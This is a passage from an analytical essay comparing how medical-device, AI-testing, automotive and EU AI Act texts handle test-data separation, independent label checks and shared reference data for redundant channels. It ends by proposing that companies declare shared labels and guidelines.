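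IEC PAS 63621, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), is a specification for managing the data that manufacturers use to train and test medical AI. A note to clause 5.2.4 states that the dataset for formal verification is separate from those for training and tuning, but the note does not use "shall", the word that marks a requirement in this document. Clause 6.2 requires manufacturers to specify, as appropriate, how much data they need and how they will divide it between training, tuning and verification, unless they document a justification for leaving this out.

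The specification has weaker requirements for who checks the labels. Under clause 5.2.3, the manufacturer verifies each dataset against its own acceptance criteria, and the introduction does not specify which part of the organisation performs each task. If those criteria repeated a mistake in the labelling instructions, labels containing that mistake would pass. Clause 6.5.4 covers annotation, but the preview shows only its heading.

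Clause 5.1 more broadly requires manufacturers to use their risk management process to determine whether data contribute to a hazardous situation. That could cover a reference error that affects two channels, if the manufacturer considers that possibility. IEC automatically withdraws specifications of this type after four years, so this one will need a successor if its requirements are to last.

### The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC's specification for testing AI

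The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the only general law among these texts. Article 3(32) defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation of a system before it goes on the market. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires data governance that covers annotation and labelling, and Article 10(3) requires training, validation and testing datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, so wrong test labels are a legal matter in themselves. Article 10 does not specify who must check the labels for errors or what to compare them with.

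In some cases, the Act provides for an outside check by a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. Under Annex VII, point 4.3, the notified body can get access to the training, validation and testing datasets where this is relevant and necessary. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, point 4.4 requires it to carry out adequate tests itself. These tests would provide an independent reference if the notified body wrote its own labelling rules, but if it reused the provider's labels, they would confirm little more than that the provider had calculated its results correctly.

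Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act mentions technical redundancy as a way to make a high-risk system robust, but sets no condition on how the provider tests the redundant parts. The Act also lets the providers of many high-risk systems assess those systems themselves, without a notified body. Cars and aircraft have their own sector rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set these requirements to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses on its own list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The binding dates are those in the Act as amended.

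ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), adapts general software-testing standards to AI in any industry. It takes its definitions of ground truth and test data from ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard, which requires test data to be disjoint from training and validation data.

Under clause 7.2, teams working on a system with several models apply data quality testing and model testing to each model, usually followed by integration testing. A company could run all these tests with one set of labels, since the clause does not require different data for each model. The document takes a risk-based approach, so a team that identified a shared guideline as a risk would have to decide how to treat it. The preview ends before clause 7.3.3, which covers data quality tests and may include checks on labels.

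### Comparing the answers

| Document | Test data separate from training data? | Independent production or check of the reference? | Different data or references for redundant channels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262-9:2018 (preview and summaries) | Not its subject | Not its subject | Only through the general analysis of dependent failures, clause 7 |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 (previews and summaries) | Yes, including sources and collection methods | No explicit rule in the summaries; dataset safety analysis could cover it | No explicit rule in the summaries; informative advice on redundancy in Annex G.1.2 |
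| UL 4600 (scope and summary) | Scope covers faulty test data, without details | Scope covers inaccurate data, without details | Not in the scope or summary |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 (introduction) | General aims; objectives in C.3.1 | General aims; objectives in C.3.1 | Not in the introduction |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (EASA's descriptions) | Proposal only; no details in the descriptions | Proposal only; no details in the descriptions | Not in the descriptions |
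| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Draft | Draft |
| NUREG/CR-6303 | Written before learned components | Different testers add diversity | Different testers, not different data |
| FDA guidance | Recommended, with a firewall | Detailed description recommended | No; joint runs serve to compare devices |
| IEC PAS 63621:2026 (preview) | Yes, clause 6.2 and a note to 5.2.4 | Manufacturer checks against its own criteria | Not in the preview |
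| EU AI Act | Yes, by definition | Notified body's own tests in some cases | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 (preview) | Yes, by definition | Not in the preview | Tests each model; no demand for different data |

The documents that address the first question answer it fairly consistently, although the meaning of "separate" ranges from having no items in common to having different sources. The second question gets partial answers, mostly about describing labels or choosing independent people. None of the public texts, previews or summaries explicitly answers the third, but the paid clauses could, such as 7.4 of ISO 26262-9 or the body of UL 4600.

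### Is the general duty enough?

One argument for leaving shared test data to dependent failure analysis is that the definition in ISO 26262 already covers any shared cause, including ones that nobody has listed. A specific rule might encourage companies to check for shared labels and stop there. Similarly, ISO/PAS 8800 avoids detailed requirements because the field changes quickly.

A badly written rule could also make testing worse. If a standard required different acceptance data for each channel, the freight company could no longer count how often the channels fail on the same input. A rule requiring separate labels would be expensive to follow, and a company could meet it by hiring two labelling firms and giving both the same guideline.

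However, the general duty works only if analysts think of the labels, and there are signs that they do not. The Eclipse S-CORE checklist omits them, as does the safety concept in the lane-detection example. With most other causes, a failed test can reveal what the analysis missed. A test does not reveal a shared reference error, because both channels pass. Companies also have a reason not to look closely, since evidence of dependence could invalidate the lower integrity levels they claimed for redundant elements.

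The objections to requiring separate data are strong, but they are much weaker against requiring companies to declare what their channels share. Such a rule could require a company to list the recordings, labels, labelling guidelines and annotation tools that each pair of channels shares. For each shared item, the company would have to present evidence that does not depend on it or allow for it in the combined failure rate. The company could still run both channels on the same scenes.

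This change would not guarantee that anyone noticed the freight company's mistake, because a reviewer might find the guideline reasonable. But someone would at least have to read it and compare it with the people the tractor could hit. The change would also be small. ISO could add reference data and labelling conventions to the initiators in Annex C of ISO 26262-9, and a matching requirement to clause 7. It has listed Part 9 as due for revision since July 2024.
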